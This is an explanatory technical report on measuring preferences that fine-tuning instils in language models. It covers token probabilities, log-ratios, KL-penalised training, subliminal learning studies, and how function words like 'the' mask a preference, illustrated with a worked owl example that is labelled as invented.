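# Measuring the learned preferences of fine-tuned language models with token probabilities and varied prompts

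## What is measured: preferences and next-token probabilities

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text. They or others may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text chosen for some purpose. Fine-tuning can change which answer the model gives when several are acceptable. For example, the model may name a different favourite animal than before, or favour one side of a dispute about values more often. Such changes are sometimes the purpose of the fine-tuning and sometimes an unintended side effect.

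Such side effects can be invisible in the training data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) study a "teacher" model that has a favourite animal and writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains on the filtered numbers and then names the teacher's animal more often. The numbers contain no mention of the animal, so the only way to detect the preference is to measure the student.

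The simplest measurement is to ask the model the same question many times and count the replies. A finer one uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which anyone who can run the model can read directly. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand will be missing from a hundred sampled replies about nine times in ten. A rise from one in a hundred thousand to one in ten thousand would almost certainly go undetected in a sample that size, but it can be seen in the probabilities.

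### From a prompt to a reply

A language model reads and predicts tokens. Mueller (2026), in *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*, defines these as units of input that are usually smaller than words. A common word such as "owl" may be a single token, and a rarer one may take two or three. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Tang and colleagues use Pythia, a family of small open models with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

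Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, called logits, can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

p(token) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

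In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words.

| Next word | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The right-hand column is the next-token distribution. Its probabilities add up to one, so a token can lose probability when another token's logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same. Common words such as "the" can hide a preference in this way.

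Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability. It is about −0.8 for "all" and about −2.5 for "that". The difference, 1.7, equals the difference between their logits (1.2 and −0.5) because the two probabilities share a denominator, which cancels out. Log-probabilities also make very small probabilities easier to work with and turn multiplication into addition.

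To write a reply, the model's software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. Most software also divides every logit by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Counting replies at a low temperature can therefore mislead, because a model could give the same answer nineteen times in twenty even though its probability at a temperature of 1 is less than a half.

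### Answers of more than one token

Many answers do not fit in a single token. Their probability follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it. Writing x for the prompt and w₁ to wₙ for the tokens of the answer:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the course slides *N-gram Language Models* (2026), the probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". Similarly, if "red" has a probability of 0.02 after a question, and "panda" has a probability of 0.5 after the question and "red", then the answer "red panda" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

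The rule is exact, but applying it to words takes some care. Several token sequences can spell the same word, although a model's tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) normally produces only one of them (Pimentel and Meister, 2024, *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*). Pimentel and Meister also found that many linguistic studies compute word probabilities incorrectly. In models such as GPT and Pythia, the tokens mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so the token for "owl" can also be the start of "owlet". Its probability covers both words, and the probability of "owl" alone also depends on how likely a new word is to begin next. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses with this correction, the measured values changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions held.

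Spelling variants also split an answer's probability across several tokens. "Owl", "owl" and "owls" can each be a separate token, as can versions with a leading space. Tang and colleagues had to exclude 43 tokens to remove ten animals from one of their training procedures.

### Base models and chat models

A base model has had only its first stage of training, on general text. It continues whatever text it receives, so a researcher gives it an unfinished sentence, such as "My favourite animal is the", and reads the next-token probabilities at the end. A chat model has also had post-training, which is all the training after that first stage. Jurafsky and Martin describe two parts of post-training. Instruction tuning uses examples of instructions with good responses, and preference alignment trains the model towards replies that have been marked as better, usually by people. Both change the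 next-token probabilities.

A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, which maintains the most common software library for open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* how a conversation becomes such a sequence. A chat template joins the messages into one text and puts special tokens between them to mark who is speaking. Chat models can use quite different markers even if they come from the same base model, and a model performs much worse with the wrong ones.

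The most important marker for a measurement is the one that opens the assistant's reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message, and the distribution then describes what a user might type next. The template also has a place for a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message. Some models have a default system prompt, which can affect the result. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a study of subliminal learning under a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, reports that the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct strongly favours the panda under its default system prompt.

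### What counts as a learned preference

In this report, a learned preference is an increased tendency, acquired in fine-tuning, to give one acceptable answer rather than others. If fine-tuning makes a model more likely to name Paris as the capital of France, the model has become more accurate, but this is not a preference because the other answers are wrong. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply the same restriction in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, where they study what leads a model to favour one acceptable answer, such as a name for a baby, over others.

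To put this in terms of probabilities, take a prompt x and a list of acceptable answers, and define the share of an answer a as

share(a | x) = P(a | x) / sum of P(b | x) over all acceptable answers b

The fine-tuned model has a learned preference for a target answer on a given prompt if the target's share is larger than it was in the reference model, which is the same model before the fine-tuning under study. Shares are compared because a target's probability can rise without the model learning a preference for it. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to reply in one word, so that every animal name becomes five times as likely to be the first word of the reply. The probability of "owl" has risen fivefold, but its share of the total probability of animal names is unchanged, so the model has learned a style of answering rather than a preference for owls.

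Tang and colleagues use the probability of the target animal instead of a share. They also measure this probability on arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal would be a very odd next word, to check that training has not simply raised the token's probability everywhere. That check would not catch a rise in the probability of all animal names on questions about animals, but they report that the effect is concentrated on the target animal.

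The definition does not address whether the model wants anything. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, write that models have preferences "in some sense" because they reliably pick certain options over others. Measuring probabilities requires no stronger sense than that, and the result does not settle whether anything in the model likes owls.

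A share is also measured with a particular prompt, so the tendency may not hold under others. Gilg and colleagues had models choose between tasks while playing different characters, and the choices of an "evil" character were slightly negatively correlated (−0.146) with those of the default assistant. A preference found under the default settings may be absent or reversed when the model plays another character.

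### Tendency, change and choice

If a fine-tuned model names the octopus whenever anyone asks for its favourite animal, the fine-tuning data is probably not the reason, because widely used assistants often give the same answer without that data. *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer ...* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) put the question to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini ten times each, and 37 of the 40 answers were "octopus". A larger informal test by Sean Harrington, *AI loves octopuses*, asked 22 models 113 times each. The octopus came first with 37% of the answers, ahead of the dolphin (24%) and the dog (12%).

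Harrington guesses that the companies' own post-training is responsible, since it rewards an intelligent and playful character that octopuses and dolphins resemble. Nobody has tested this properly. If he is right, the preference for octopuses is learned relative to the base model but not relative to the released assistant. The choice of reference model therefore determines which stage of training the measurement captures.

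The octopus example concerns a model's absolute tendency, which is how probable an answer is in the fine-tuned model alone. This tendency can be measured in more than one way. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) scores a fixed list of 16 candidate answers and reports the target's probability, the gap in log-probability between the target and the rest, and the target's rank. Users of the model will notice its absolute tendency, but measuring it doesn't show where the tendency came from.

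Measuring a learned preference requires the change from the reference model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* gives rates before fine-tuning of 1.3% for the owl, 4.7% for the eagle and 9.5% for the cat. If fine-tuning doubled the eagle's rate to 9.4% and left the cat's unchanged, the cat's rate would still be higher, although only the preference for the eagle had increased. Tang and colleagues also subtract the result for a matched control, a model trained in the same way on data that lack the preference. This removes the effects that such training has on the probabilities regardless of the data's content.

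Other studies measure a choice between two named options. Blumer and colleagues show a model two names, numbers or fictional cities and ask which it prefers; all five models in their main comparison chose the larger of two numbers 70 to 79% of the time. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of how the phrasing of training text affects a model's reasoning about animal welfare, gives the model two answers, one favourable to animals and one not, and compares their log-probabilities instead of asking it to choose. The log-probabilities are averaged per token so that the longer answer is not penalised. This method suits disputed values, because an opinion about them rarely fits in one word. But it shows only which of the two answers is more probable, and the model might write neither when asked an open question.

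The octopus example also shows how much the question affects the answer. The result from any single question could be mistaken for the model's preference. When Harrington asked for the "best" animal, 78% of the answers were dogs, and when he asked for the "greatest", more than 40% were whales. When Schwitzgebel asked first for the *second*-favourite animal, the answer was the octopus in 11 of 12 conversations, and the favourite named afterwards was a crow, a raven or the crow family in 8 of the 12.

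### The steps of a measurement

The following sections share an example in which a research team fine-tunes a chat model on data that favour owls and wants to know whether the model has learned to prefer them. The team, the model and all the results are invented.

The team's work runs in this order:

1. Choose the target answer, the other acceptable answers and the reference model, and train a matched control.
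2. Word a prompt so that the next token is the answer itself, and not a word such as "the" that comes before it.
3. Run the fine-tuned model and the reference model on exactly the same tokens, chat template and system prompt included, and record both next-token distributions.
4. Add up the probability of each answer over its different spellings, and turn the difference between the two models into a score.
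5. Repeat with other wordings, and with the options in the opposite order wherever the prompt names them.
6. Put the matched control through the same prompts and subtract its score, then try all the models on unrelated prompts where "owl" would be out of place, to check that training has not made the word more probable everywhere.
7. Compare the score with what the fine-tuned model writes when it answers freely and, if the team has access to them, with the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its logits).

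## How post-training changes next-token probabilities

Most of the changes post-training makes are unrelated to preferences such as a favourite animal. Post-training teaches a model how to open a reply, how to format it and when to stop, and each of these habits lowers the probability of other tokens. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its reference model therefore picks up these changes along with any learned preference. How large they are and where in the reply they occur depend partly on the training method.

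### What each training method raises and lowers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example replies. At each position of an example, the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) is −log p, where p is the model's probability for the token that comes next in the example. If training could adjust the logits directly, one small step would raise that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lower every other token's logit in proportion to the other token's probability. In the four-word distribution from Jurafsky and Martin, if the example continues with "your" (probability 0.15), the logit of "your" rises by 0.85 units, while the logits of "all", "the" and "that" fall by 0.44, 0.33 and 0.08.

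The loss is smallest when the model gives the example reply a probability of one, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* If the data contain several replies to the same prompt, the loss is smallest when the model gives each one a probability equal to its share of those replies. Training usually stops before reaching either minimum. The loss counts every token of the reply, so an example such as "My favourite animal is the owl" trains the model to begin with "My" as well as to end with "owl".

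Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Write y⁺ for the better reply, y⁻ for the worse one and p_ref for the reference model's probabilities. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give the loss for one pair as −log σ(kρ), where k is a positive constant, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), and

ρ = [log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)] − [log p_ref(y⁺|x) − log p_ref(y⁻|x)]

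The quantity ρ measures how much the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities has widened since training began, and the loss depends only on ρ. For example, the gap widens by 2 if the better reply's log-probability rises by 1 and the worse reply's falls by 1. It also widens by 2, giving the same loss, if the better reply's falls by 1 and the worse reply's falls by 3. A reply labelled as better in the data can therefore become less probable during DPO.

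In reinforcement learning, the model trains on replies it writes itself, so it needs no example replies. A scoring rule gives each reply a number called its reward, and training makes high-reward replies more probable. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human judgements, or from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several replies to one prompt, and training raises the probability of replies whose reward is above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. A reply that the model never writes gets no reward, so its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other replies.

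### The best possible result under a KL penalty

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, explain that this protects the model's fluency and discourages it from exploiting flaws in the reward. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio between two distributions:

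KL(p ‖ p_ref) = sum over all replies y of p(y) × log(p(y) / p_ref(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a single prompt, training then tries to maximise

sum of p(y) r(y) − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where r(y) is the reward of reply y. The constant β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, so a larger β lets the model move further. (Many papers on DPO use the same letter for the inverse of this quantity, which is the constant k above.)

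The best distribution follows in a few steps. Multiplying the whole expression by β does not change which p is best, and it allows everything to go into one sum:

sum of p(y) × [βr(y) + log p_ref(y) − log p(y)]

Now define a new distribution, p*, by multiplying each reference probability by exp(βr) and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one. With the prompt x written back in:

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) exp(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

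Z(x) = sum over all replies y of p_ref(y|x) exp(βr(x,y))

Taking logarithms shows that βr + log p_ref equals log p* + log Z. Substituting this into the sum turns it into

log Z − KL(p ‖ p*)

Z does not depend on p, and the KL divergence is never below zero. The expression is therefore largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals p*.

In other words, the ideal result of this training is the reference model's own distribution, reweighted towards replies with higher rewards. Dividing by p_ref and taking logarithms gives the log-ratio of any answer a:

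log(p*(a|x) / p_ref(a|x)) = βr(x,a) − log Z(x)

The term log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. It cancels when a researcher subtracts the log-ratio of another answer b:

log-ratio of a − log-ratio of b = β × [r(x,a) − r(x,b)]

The starting probabilities also cancel, so the difference is unaffected if a model named the octopus far more often than the owl before training. DPO uses the same identity. Its ρ is the difference between two log-ratios, and DPO fits this difference to the preference data without training a separate reward model.

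In the invented owl example, suppose the team's data amount to a reward of 1 for the reply "Owl" and 0 for every other reply, and β is 2.

| Reply | Reference probability | Probability × exp(βr) | Ideal probability after training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 0.02 | 0.148 | 0.131 | 1.88 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.177 | −0.12 |
| All others together | 0.78 | 0.780 | 0.692 | −0.12 |

*Invented numbers. Z is the total of the third column, 1.128.*

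The log-ratios of "Owl" and "Dog" differ by 2.00, which is β times the reward difference. The log-ratio of "Owl" alone is lower, at 1.88, because it includes −log Z. Nothing in the data counted against dogs, but the probability of "Dog" fell because the probabilities must add up to one.

The reweighting is exponential, so its effect grows quickly with β. At β = 5, the same reward would raise the probability of "Owl" from 0.02 to 0.75. Dierking and colleagues point out that this can turn a slight majority among the people who rate replies into a strong preference in the model. In their experiments on cultural values, a larger β or longer training made the favoured side more dominant.

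### How real training differs from the ideal

The formula gives the best of all possible distributions, which a real network may not reach. The network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that suits one prompt also alters the replies to others. Training also stops after a limited number of steps.

A model trained by reinforcement learning must also happen to write a rewarded reply before training can reinforce it. Clay and colleagues tested this with a film quotation, rewarding only replies that contained the whole sentence. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quotation with a probability of about 3.5%, made no progress for about 40 training steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned it. The ideal formula has no such threshold, since at β = 10 a reward of 1 would raise a reply's probability from 0.5% to 99%. Clay and colleagues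 argue that the obstacle is specific to all-or-nothing rewards, and that a reward with partial credit can teach replies that the model almost never wrote at the start. SFT avoids the obstacle because the training data supply the reply.

A difference in log-ratios therefore reliably shows which answer gained more, but it is a poor estimate of the difference in reward, because the researcher rarely knows β and after plain SFT there is no reward to recover. The identity also applies to whole replies, not to single tokens. Many different replies can share a first token such as "the", so that token's log-ratio mixes the effects of all their rewards.

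### How many positions change

Another way to study post-training is to go through a reply token by token and count where the base and post-trained models disagree. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced a simple version of this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, using models that are now old, such as Llama-2. The post-trained model writes a reply, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researcher gives the base model the same preceding text and checks how highly it ranks the token the post-trained model chose.

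- At an unshifted position, the token is also the base model's first choice.
- At a marginal position, the token ranks second or third in the base model.
- At a shifted position, the token ranks fourth or lower.

Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. The shifted tokens were mostly words that expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

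In *The Imitation Game* (September 2026), Zhang, Liao and colleagues use the same categories to compare two training methods, SFT and GRPO. They trained models on reasoning problems they built from computer programs. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted, 15.6% were marginal and 5.5% were shifted. After GRPO, the figures were 95.1%, 4.8% and 0.2%. The shifted words after SFT included some from the wording of the problems, such as "requested" and "allowed", while those after GRPO were more often calculation terms, such as "count" and "sum".

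The gap between the methods is large, but it was measured on reasoning and maths problems, and questions about favourite animals may behave differently. Other work on reasoning found a gap in the same direction. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares whole distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and can't exceed 0.69. In models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions after one form of reinforcement learning and at more than 98% after another. The first form had no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot be the only reason most positions stay almost the same. SFT changed many more positions than either form.

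Some kinds of reinforcement learning change next-token probabilities more than others. *Rebellious Student* (2026) finds that GRPO keeps them close to the base model's at most positions, whereas RLRT, a method designed to make a model explore new lines of reasoning, changes them at far more positions. Where the RLRT model and the base model differ strongly, they share only about half of their 20 most probable tokens.

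These counts are weak evidence of whether a model has acquired a preference, because they are insensitive to changes in small probabilities. In the invented example, "Owl" becomes more than six times as probable but remains less probable than "Dog". If each reply were a single token, Lin and colleagues' method would count the position as unshifted. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a similar weakness. If a token's probability rises from one in a hundred thousand to one in ten thousand, and the other tokens' probabilities fall evenly to compensate, the divergence is only about 0.00002, while *Sparse but Critical* and *Rebellious Student* both set their threshold for a high divergence at 0.1. To detect a preference, a researcher has to look at the answers themselves.

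Lin and colleagues found the largest changes in next-token probabilities near the start of a reply. *Sparse but Critical* reports the same pattern for both reinforcement learning and SFT, with a smaller increase in changes near the end after reinforcement learning. Measuring the first token of a reply therefore captures a position where post-training tends to change probabilities the most.

### The branching factor

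Post-training also greatly reduces the number of likely continuations at the start of a reply. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step.

The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H = −(sum over all tokens of p(token) × log p(token))

Raising e to the power of H turns the entropy into an effective number of choices. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the result is 4. Jurafsky and Martin's four-word distribution is uneven, so the result is lower, about 3.4. If one token has a probability of 0.955 and another has the remaining 0.045, the result is about 1.2. For a whole reply, Yang and colleagues average the entropy over all positions and then raise e to the power of that average, which they estimate from 50 sampled replies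 to each prompt.

One study compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. Post-training typically cut the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, by a factor of 2 to 5 over the reply. The reduction was often larger at the beginning, where in one example the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2. It was much smaller on science questions at a temperature of 0.6, where Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its post-trained version 1.28. The lower temperature had already concentrated the base model's probabilities, which left little room for a difference.

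More than one training stage reduces the branching factor. On a story-writing task, SFT cut it by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a separate set of models, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or another reinforcement learning method, PPO, then reduced it to 2.17.

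Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training steers a model towards opening words such as "Sure", and that the text that follows these words was already predictable in the base model. To test this, they let a base model write most of a reply and had a small post-trained model supply a word wherever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these substitutions came early in the reply, and the branching factor of the base model's text dropped. The result fits their explanation but doesn't rule out other effects of post-training.

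The branching factor also tends to fall as a reply gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. The spread of the next-token distribution therefore depends on the words just before it, including any that a researcher writes on the model's behalf.

### What this does to a reading of the first token

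A chat model might begin nearly every reply to a question about animals with the same stock phrase. If the first token of that phrase has a probability of 0.95, all the animal names together have at most 0.05. They may have far less, because that 0.05 also includes other opening words.

This makes the raw probability of an answer misleading when the reference is a base model. In an invented example, animal names have a total probability of 0.30 at the first token in the base model, of which "cat" has 0.03. After post-training, their total is 0.01, of which "cat" has 0.002. The probability of "cat" has fallen to a fifteenth of what it was, but its share among the animal names has doubled, from 10% to 20%. By the definition of a learned preference used here, the model has come to prefer cats.

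When the reference is a chat model, as in the owl example, both models have already undergone this narrowing, so it mostly cancels out. But the answers still have very little probability at the first token, and further fine-tuning that changes how replies begin can shift all of their probabilities.

Text-generation software often discards the least probable tokens before it draws one. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reached 0.9. This is reasonable for describing typical replies, but it could remove every animal name from a narrow distribution. To measure a preference, a researcher should read the full distribution at a temperature of 1.

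### How a preference can come from unrelated data

The ideal formula covers only prompts for which there is a reward, so it does not explain how training on one kind of text can change answers to a quite different question. Aden-Ali and colleagues propose an explanation that starts from a regularity in log-probabilities, which they call log-linearity. They represent a system prompt s by a list of numbers ψ(s), and a user's prompt p together with a reply r by another list of the same length, φ(p,r). The log-probability of the reply is then approximately the inner product of the two lists, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries:

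log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p,r)

Their next assumption is that fine-tuning leaves φ almost unchanged and mainly moves ψ(∅), the list that stands for having no system prompt. The log-ratio of any reply then follows by subtraction:

log P_fine-tuned(r | p) − log P_ref(r | p) ≈ [ψ_fine-tuned(∅) − ψ_ref(∅)] · φ(p,r)

The bracketed term is the same for every prompt and reply. If training on budgeting advice moves this term in roughly the same direction as an instruction to love owls would, mentions of owls become more probable in answers about animals too.

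To use this, Aden-Ali and colleagues developed a way of choosing training data from an existing collection of preference pairs. For each pair, they calculate how much a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, increases a "teacher" model's preference for the better reply over the worse one. They divide this increase by the combined length of the two replies and keep the pairs with the largest positive values. They then train a "student" model on those pairs with DPO, without any system prompt.

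In the Spanish experiment, they first removed all Spanish text from the collection, but the student still came to answer English questions mostly in Spanish. Similar training worked for most of the other common languages they tried. Before training, the same models answered almost entirely in English.

In this experiment, Aden-Ali and colleagues cut the replies in the training data short, which is not normal practice, although they expect similar effects with full-length replies. The effect varied when the student and the teacher were different models. The share of text in the target language fluctuated during training, and the student often ended up repeating itself in loops.

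A more direct test of log-linearity used animals. If the theory is right, fine-tuning on the chosen pairs should shift a model's log-probabilities the same way the system prompt does. For owls, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.54 when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.11 when the teacher came from another family. The first correlation is well above zero but accounts for less than a third of the variation, so log-linearity can explain only part of what fine-tuning does.

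The animal experiment measured how often a model mentions an animal, which is not the same as preferring it. The system prompt told the teacher to love the animal and to mention it in everything it wrote. Aden-Ali and colleagues then counted mentions in answers to questions unrelated to animals, such as how to plan a budget. When teacher and student were the same model, about 30% of the answers mentioned the target animal.

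## Why common function words hide a learned preference

English usually puts an article before an animal's name, so "the" is the most likely next token after "My favourite animal is", whichever animal the sentence goes on to name. A researcher who compares the fine-tuned and reference models at this token may find almost no difference, even if the fine-tuned model then names owls fifteen times as often.

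Linguists call words such as "the", "a" and "of" function words, because their role is mainly grammatical, and words such as "owl" content words. Function words are few, very common and relatively easy to predict. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, measured how much easier they are to predict than content words. They labelled the most frequent tokens in a large body of training text as function tokens until the set covered 40% of all occurrences, which took only 122 tokens, including some punctuation marks. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch and recorded its loss separately for four kinds of prediction.

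| Current token | Next token | Loss | exp(−loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Function | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| Function | Function | 1.87 | 0.15 |
| Content | Content | 3.08 | 0.05 |
| Function | Content | 4.27 | 0.01 |

The last column gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the actual next token. This probability is more than ten times as high for function tokens as for content tokens that follow a function token. A function word usually comes after "My favourite animal is", so the model can be confident about the next token, which depends little on the choice of animal.

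### The masking effect

The ideal formula for training under a KL penalty, derived in the previous section, shows how completely "the" can hide a preference. The new probability of a first token t is the sum of the formula over all the replies that begin with it:

p*(t) = sum over replies y beginning with t of p_ref(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z

The sum, leaving out the division by Z, equals p_ref(t) times the average of exp(βr) over the replies that begin with t. Z is the same average over all replies. Writing E for an average over the reference model's replies, the first token therefore changes by the factor

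p*(t) / p_ref(t) = E[exp(βr) | t] / E[exp(βr)]

An opening word gains probability only if it leads to rewarded replies more often than the average opening word does. If the answers after "the" are distributed like the answers overall, fine-tuning leaves the probability of "the" unchanged.

In the invented owl example, suppose the reference model continues "My favourite animal is" with either "the" (probability 0.90) or "definitely" (0.10). After either word, the probability that it goes on to name the owl is 0.02. Training multiplies the weight of every reply that names the owl by 21 and leaves the other weights unchanged. This corresponds to a reward of 1 at a β of about 3.04, which is stronger training than in the earlier table, where β was 2. The average of exp(βr) is 0.02 × 21 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.40 after either word, and therefore over all replies.

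| | Reference model | Fine-tuned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "definitely" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "owl" after "the" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 |
| "the owl" | 0.018 | 0.27 | 2.71 |

*Invented numbers.*

The model now names the owl in 30% of its replies instead of 2%, but the probabilities of the opening words have not changed. Even if stronger training made the model name the owl 99% of the time, the probability of "the" would stay at 0.90.

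The same reasoning applies at every position in a reply. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive a formula for single tokens. Writing s for the text so far and s′ for the same text with the token t added, and using β as above (theirs is the inverse), it becomes

log(p*(t|s) / p_ref(t|s)) = β × [r(s,t) + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r(s,t) is any reward given for the token itself, and V(s) = (1/β) log E[exp(β × reward still to come) | s] measures the prospects of reward from s onward. A token's log-ratio therefore depends on how much the token improves those prospects. "The" doesn't change them, so its log-ratio is zero. "Owl" secures the reward, so it accounts for the reply's entire log-ratio.

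This may partly explain why *Sparse but Critical* found almost no change at most positions after reinforcement learning. Many tokens in a worked solution have little effect on whether the answer will be right. However, limited training would also leave many positions unchanged.

### What real training does to the first token

The log-ratio of "the" is zero only because both opening words lead to the owl equally often. If "definitely" led to the owl with a probability of 0.05 instead, the same training would raise "definitely" from 0.10 to 0.14 and lower "the" from 0.90 to 0.86. This small change would not identify the animal, because training that favoured dogs would have the same effect if dogs were more common after "definitely".

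Supervised fine-tuning on sentences such as "My favourite animal is the owl" raises the probability of "the" as well as "owl", but examples about dogs would raise the probability of "the" just as much.

A researcher could ignore "the" and look up "owl" at the same position, since the model gives every token some probability. Suppose the reference model gives "owl" a probability of 0.00002 as the next token, in an ungrammatical reply that skips the article. Under the ideal formula, every reply that names the owl becomes 15 times as likely, so this one reaches 0.0003. In theory, the log-ratio of "owl" still reflects the preference even where "the" has nearly all the probability.

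The model almost never writes this reply, and ordinary fine-tuning data will not contain it, so the real change in its probability could be much larger or smaller than the change after "the".

Such low probabilities can still carry information about a preference. Tang and colleagues trained student models on only the teacher's ten likeliest tokens at each position of general text. A teacher with a favourite animal placed tokens related to that animal in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did. But the animal's own tokens were not among the 20 that appeared there most often, and most of the changes in the top ten involved tokens unrelated to animals. When they removed the animal names from the training signal, much less of the preference reached the student. A list of the teacher's most common predictions would therefore have missed tokens that were very important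 for passing on the preference.

Function words can also make two models look different when neither prefers any particular answer. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares the first-token probabilities of Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning. The pre-trained model tended to give words such as "the" and "a" more probability than the fine-tuned versions did. The paper renormalises the outputs before calculating the KL divergence, because these words could otherwise distort the comparison.

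Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of "the" from 0.60 to 0.30 and raises the probability of every other token in proportion. The KL divergence at the first token is then 0.18, even though the animals' probabilities relative to one another have not changed. In the owl example, the model has learned a strong preference, but the divergence at the first token is zero.

### When "a" or "an" reveals the preference

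English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so a preference for owls should make "an" more likely and "a" less likely in any sentence that calls for one of these two articles.

Suppose the owl team uses the unfinished sentence "If I could be any animal, I would be". The reference model continues with "a" (0.88) or "an" (0.12). It names the owl with a probability of 0.02 overall, and always after "an". The same training as before has this effect:

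| | Reference model | Fine-tuned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.88 | 0.63 | −0.34 |
| "an" | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| "owl" after "an" | 0.17 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| "an owl" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.71 |

*Invented numbers.*

The log-ratio of "an owl" is 2.71, the same as for "the owl", but here about two-fifths of it comes from the article. The article gives only partial information about the noun. An equally strong preference for eagles, starting from the same probabilities, would raise the probability of "an" by the same amount, and one for pandas would lower it from 0.12 to about 0.09.

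In a real model, this shift can happen only if the activations already carry information about the noun when the model computes the article's probability. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this in the Qwen-3 family with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected continuation is "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of cases that required it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a".

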